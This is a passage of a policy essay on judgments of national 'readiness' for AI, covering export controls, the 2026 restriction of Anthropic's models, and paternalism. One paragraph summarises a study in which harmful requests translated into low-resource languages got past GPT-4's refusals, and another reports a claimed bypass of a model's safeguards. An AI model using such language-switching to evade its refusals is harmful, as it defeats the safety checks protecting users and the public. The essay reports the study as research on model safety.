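The British consultancy Oxford Insights grades governments rather than economies. Its 2025 index uses 69 indicators to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, according to a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China came sixth out of 195 countries with 75.55 points out of 100, and the Philippines came 49th with 57.76. The Philippines did badly on computing infrastructure and resilience. Egypt scored almost the same, 57.5, but got 100 for its capacity to make AI policy, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt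 ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. A government can do well on policy even if some of its clinics, in Aswan for example, have poor connections.

A national figure also hides differences between people. ICTworks, a site about technology in developing countries, criticises the IMF's index for obscuring gaps between town and country, men and women, and rich and poor. Suppose 40% of a country's people live in cities, where 90% are online, and the rest live in villages, where 30% are. The national figure is 54%, the same as in a country where 54% are online in both cities and villages, but the two governments have different problems.

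Both indices mix statistical claims about individuals with collective claims about the country. The IMF's index combines people's digital skills with the effectiveness of their government. A country with a middling score could therefore have skilled people and bad courts, or good courts and few people who can code.

These are reasonable objections to treating a score as a judgment of a people. They matter less when a finance minister uses the score to choose between spending on broadband and spending on schools. World Bank researchers use the IMF's scores to look for countries that do better than expected given their economies, hoping to learn from them. A low score harms people only when someone uses it as a reason to refuse them something.

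### Chips by tier

The American government has denied people access to much advanced AI technology, but for reasons other than unreadiness. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI diffusion rule. It tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

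The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. More than a hundred others, including Bangladesh and Switzerland, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 of the best chips by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that met security standards.

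That cap was the same for India as for Iceland. It allowed one chip for every 28,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders, so the administration can hardly have based it on what each people needed or could manage. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the cap was meant to prevent hostile countries from using AI for cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and to make sure the world's AI "runs on American rails."

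In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule after complaints from the industry and other countries, as AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. Legally, the administration only promised not to enforce the rule. That autumn the Commerce Department asked for comments in the Federal Register (2025) on a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and in March 2026 it invited companies to propose them. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a two-track policy of reviewing chip sales more tightly and promoting American systems.

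The government formally removed most of the diffusion rule only on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with a large amount of computing. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The replacement also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. American companies in those countries are largely exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop people getting round existing restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

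Comparing these decisions with the IMF's scores shows how little readiness had to do with them.

| Country | IMF score for 2023 | Tier in January 2025 | New licence requirement in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.80 | Middle | Yes |
| Denmark | 0.78 | Top | No |
| China | 0.63 | Bottom | Already restricted |
| India | 0.49 | Middle | No |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 | Middle | No |

Singapore has the highest score here and now faces more chip restrictions than Bangladesh, which has the lowest. That is nearly the opposite of what a government would do if it wanted to keep chips from people who could not handle them. The United States restricts China largely because Chinese engineers are highly capable.

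AI companies also exclude countries. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places where people may use their models, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services. Hong Kong is missing from OpenAI's list too, but universities there have offered their staff and students OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. So the exclusion was evidently not based on doubts that people in Hong Kong could use a chatbot sensibly.

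### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected companies and agencies, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) recounts that Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In early June it offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards.

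Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both Fable 5 and its newest Mythos model for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States." Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order covered even allied governments' security teams and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

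Accounts differ on why the government acted. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to have found a way round Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the safeguards were Fable's and that getting round them could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the American foreign-policy institute CFR, reports two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other is that the order was part of the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

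None of these explanations depends on foreigners being unable to use the models well, and if Sacks was right, the danger came from people who could use them very well.

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A Danish engineer could therefore use the model if she worked for an American bank on the list, but not if she worked for a Danish bank. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

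OpenAI had a similar but less dramatic experience. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, then got approval for a broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for future models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign ministry seeking access therefore has no list of conditions to meet, whereas Iraq had five in 1931.

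Allies noticed how dependent they were on the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes Europeans who were tired of waiting for Washington to decide which of them could use the models best suited to cyber operations. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that decisions about who gets access are quietly moving out of open politics.

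### How much of this is paternalism

Hardly any of these restrictions meet even Grill's broad test. An official appeal to the good of those excluded would be enough, even if it were insincere, but American officials have justified the restrictions almost entirely by the safety and economic interests of the United States.

A restriction of that kind needs a different defence. Mill thought that society may stop a competent adult from harming others, so a government doesn't have to show that Chinese engineers are incompetent before refusing them chips. It should instead have to show that the people it excludes, or others who would get the technology from them, are likely to do serious harm. It should also show that excluding them reduces the harm and that no narrower measure would work about as well.

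The order of 12 June did badly on the last point, since the government itself found a narrower measure within two weeks. Limits on chips do better, because a buyer can resell a chip, and an American inspector is unlikely to see what a Chinese military laboratory does with one. Even so, a blanket rule treats a Chinese hospital that wants chips to read X-rays as dangerous because of what others in China might do with them, so the hospital has a complaint much like the one competent colonial subjects had.

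The official reason for adding the five countries in November is the risk that someone there will divert the chips. To infer from this that Malaysia's institutions are too weak to stop the diversion is to make a collective claim. This claim is better than most that colonial rulers made, because a Malaysian minister could use shipping records to challenge it. The rule isn't paternalistic, because it is meant to protect American security, not Malaysians.

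Some other gaps in access have legal or commercial causes and don't reflect a judgment about a people's maturity. American sanctions keep most services out of North Korea. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data-protection regulator objected to how the company handled personal information. Google released its chatbot Bard in Britain months before it did in the European Union, where it was dealing with questions from regulators.

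Hardly anyone, then, has justified excluding a country from advanced AI as being for that country's own good. The closest example in the readiness literature is advice. ICTworks likes the IMF's distinction between foundations, such as broadband and education, and later stages, such as innovation, because it discourages poor countries from "pursuing advanced capabilities without basic building blocks." Governments are free to ignore this advice. A lender would come closer to paternalism if it refused to finance a supercomputer until a country had improved its primary schools, and said that this was for the country's own good.

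Refusing to sell something is also milder than governing people against their will. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence, but no people has an equally strong claim to another country's newest software. The difference shrinks once people depend on what they have bought. For example, if a hospital has built its records system around a foreign model, suddenly cutting off access interferes with the hospital's work.

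### Bangladesh as a test

The paternalist argument is still worth testing because a company could easily make it. Suppose an AI company withheld its best model from Bangladesh, arguing that people there would fall for scams, believe fabricated news and follow bad medical advice. No company appears to have said this about Bangladesh, but one that wanted to could cite the country's IMF score of 0.38.

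Bangladesh has people who know a great deal about language models. Researchers at BUET, its main engineering university, led the work on XL-Sum, a collection of about a million news articles with summaries in 44 languages, published in 2021. They also built BanglaBERT, a model trained on Bengali text. They would be better than almost anyone in San Francisco at finding where a new model goes wrong in Bengali. The country's central bank supervises mobile-payment services with tens of millions of users, many of whom had never had a bank account. It would be absurd to tell these researchers and supervisors that they were not ready for a chatbot.

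Even if the researchers are exceptions, the company sells access one account at a time, so it doesn't have to treat them like everyone else. It already checks some users' ages, and it could ask a Bangladeshi bank to prove its identity. It also sells to any adult American with a credit card, including many who fall for scams. To justify excluding Bangladeshis as incompetent, it would have to believe that the most careful Bangladeshi is less fit to use its AI than the most gullible American. Mill used the same argument to mock the ban on women in public office.

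A better argument concerns the product. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into other languages to see whether the model would still refuse them. An attacker who could try several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded with 79% of the requests. With a group of better-documented languages that included Bengali, the figure was about 22%. Those results are old, and later models may be much better. But if a model is still less safe in some languages, it is the model that is not ready for those who speak them. The company can fix that, and in the meantime it could limit what the model does in those languages without excluding the country. (An American can type in Zulu too.)

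### Defences that people share

The claim that a whole country is unready for advanced AI is much harder to answer than the same claim about an individual. Some dangers from AI reach people through institutions they share, and an expert's own knowledge does not protect her from those dangers.

In February 2016 hackers broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders in its name to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held its dollars. The orders totaled nearly a billion dollars. Most failed, but 81 million dollars reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos there. American investigators later blamed North Korea. The loss fell on the country's reserves, so all Bangladeshis shared it, including those who were careful about computer security.

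A supply of experts does not solve this. Suppose a hundred banks share a payment network, and a break-in at any of them would harm them all. Each of 99 banks has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, and the last has a 50% chance. If the chances are independent, all hundred hold out only about 45% of the time. Making the 99 good banks perfect would raise this to 50%, while improving only the weak one to 90% would raise it to about 82%.

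Disinformation can spread harm in a similar way. In Myanmar, military officers and others used Facebook to stir up hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before the army drove more than 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017. Facebook reportedly had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese in early 2015. A Rohingya teacher who recognised every false post was still in danger from people who believed them.

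So a defender of restrictions could accept everything said about the researchers at BUET and still say that Bangladesh is not ready. That might well be true of the country's defences, but it is much less clear that keeping the model out would help.

The hackers of 2016 were not ordinary Bangladeshi customers. If attackers abroad can get a capable model, cutting off Bangladesh denies it only to the defenders. Attackers often can, since some of the best models have weights that anyone may download. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium." If that gap is six months, withholding a model delays attackers by at most about six months, and the delay helps only if people use it to repair their systems.

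Anthropic's first, limited release of Mythos followed the shared-defence argument, which seems sound. The argument supports giving the model early to whoever defends the most vulnerable systems, but the order of 12 June took it away from defenders in partner countries. Payment systems cross borders, as the New York bank discovered, so a rich country also gains when a poor one patches its software. The argument can justify making the general public wait a few months, but not the security staff of Bangladesh's central bank.

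Vetting users individually would deal with much of the cyber risk. A country may have only a few hundred banks, hospitals, power companies and agencies whose defences matter most, few enough to check them all. But the vetting would probably happen in Washington or San Francisco, where an engineer from Dhaka would be unknown. The list of 26 June suggests whom the examiners would trust first. Vetting would also do little about disinformation, which takes no special skill to produce.

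Helping to build institutions addresses the problem more directly. After the theft, SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, set security requirements for all its members and made them report each year on their compliance. A bank in Zurich had to meet the same standard as one in Dhaka. This tested the institution that posed the risk without judging its nation. But the process took years, and flaws that an AI model finds in an afternoon could be exploited long before the next annual report.

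One advantage of leaving the decision to the country's own government is that the people deciding have to live with the results. When Italy's regulator stopped ChatGPT for Italians, Italian politicians had to answer for it. But a government is not the same as its people. In July 2024 Bangladesh's government cut off the internet while its security forces were killing protesters, and protests drove the prime minister out of the country within weeks. A government like that might ban an AI model because it feared what citizens would do with it, and say it was protecting them from false news.

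Still, this seems the best place to make any decision that really is about Bangladeshis' own good. Foreign companies and governments may refuse to supply something that threatens other people. They can also tell the Bangladeshi government what the model gets wrong in Bengali, and decline to help a government that is shooting its critics. Bangladeshis might still take bad advice from a machine, but they have at least as much right as Americans to find out for themselves whether its advice is good.

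### Answers from the countries judged

Officials in the affected countries have mostly argued that their countries can be trusted, and have seldom needed to argue, as Naoroji did, that their people are capable. The diffusion rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, replied that selling chips to all of them was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk." This was a sensible reply to a rule based on security concerns.

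India disputed a judgment about its ability at Davos in January 2026. The head of the IMF had put it in a second group of AI powers, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that it belonged in the first, citing a Stanford ranking that placed it third. Both judgments may be fair. India has very many skilled programmers, who raise its place in a ranking of AI activity, and hundreds of millions of people with little schooling, who lower its average on the IMF's measures. Vaishnaw answered one national score with another, and an employer could learn little from either about an individual programmer from Bihar.

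Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. He treated the ban as an obstacle to work around, and six months later DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The release was clear evidence against the claim that China is incompetent, but not against the claim that China is dangerous, which it may even have strengthened in Washington.

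Lack of money excludes many researchers in poorer countries more effectively than any American rule. Zindi, a network of African data scientists, found in a survey reported in 2024 that only about 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. A low readiness score partly reflects this shortage. Withholding computers because of the score would prolong the shortage, repeating the mistake of the tutors in China who never finished the census.

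China's government has used such grievances to its advantage. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026, while G7 leaders discussed access to American models for "trusted partners," China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. China's government is an unlikely champion of open access because it censors its own chatbots, and it would gain influence if poorer countries relied on Chinese systems. But its offer treats those countries as customers whose choice matters, while the G7 discussion left most of them out.

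Winter-Levy takes a more hard-headed view and advises middle-sized powers to find something that the United States needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A country with such leverage does not have to persuade anybody that it is ready, but Bangladesh has nothing comparable, however good its researchers are.

### Humanity as the child

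Some writers think that nobody is ready. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humans facing the prospect of machines far more intelligent than themselves to small children playing with a bomb. He wrote that a sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but that there are many children, each with a trigger, and no adult in sight.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it." He worried about AI systems escaping control, terrorists using them to make biological weapons, governments using them to seize or keep power, and mass job losses.

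This is a collective claim on the largest scale. Amodei doubted that laws, companies and states could cope, and he could be right even if many individuals were wise. The group-heterogeneity objection still has some force, since a careful laboratory could complain that a general halt punished it for others' recklessness. But a disaster would harm the careful too, and if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks, stopping a laboratory mainly protects other people.

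Calling all of humanity immature, including the person making the judgment, avoids the insult of ranking an engineer in Dhaka below one in California. It also rules out guardianship, the usual remedy. Mill could propose that civilised people govern the rest, and Sun Yat-sen could appoint his party as tutor. If everyone is immature, there is no guardian to appoint, and people can only agree on rules that also bind themselves. A judge who would have to obey the same rules also has less reason to exaggerate the danger, though he may have more reason to play it down.

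In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement with conditions of this kind. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The conditions apply equally to every country. As with Iraq, though, somebody would have to decide when they had been met, and the statement did not name anyone to do so.

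People who include themselves in a judgment of immaturity sometimes exempt themselves later. Amodei's diagnosis was about humanity, but several of his remedies distinguish between countries. He wanted democracies to deny chips to China so that they would have more time to build the technology carefully, and he thought that stopping altogether was unworkable because others would carry on. He has reasons for this, since the Chinese government watches its citizens closely and no election can remove it. These are reasons to think that China is dangerous, but they do not show that the United States is mature. A reader in Beijing could fairly point out that an essay by the head of an American company had turned humanity's immaturity into a case for an American lead.

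Amodei was more even-handed than that reader might expect. He also listed democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse the technology, and admitted that it was awkward for him to say so. Rozenshtein notes that in early June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Days later the government blocked two of Anthropic's models, although it had none of the published standards he had asked for. Anthropic said that the evidence did not justify the decision, which may be true, though a company would be expected to say so anyway.

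A rule for all of humanity would require a single decision for everyone, and the institutions for making one are weak. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Chatham House called serious global rules a non-starter without the United States, which prefers to deal with one partner at a time. If the United States and China agreed on a pause, it would also bind the researchers at BUET, who would have had no vote on it. The pause would delay any medicines that AI might have found for them, but it might also save their lives.
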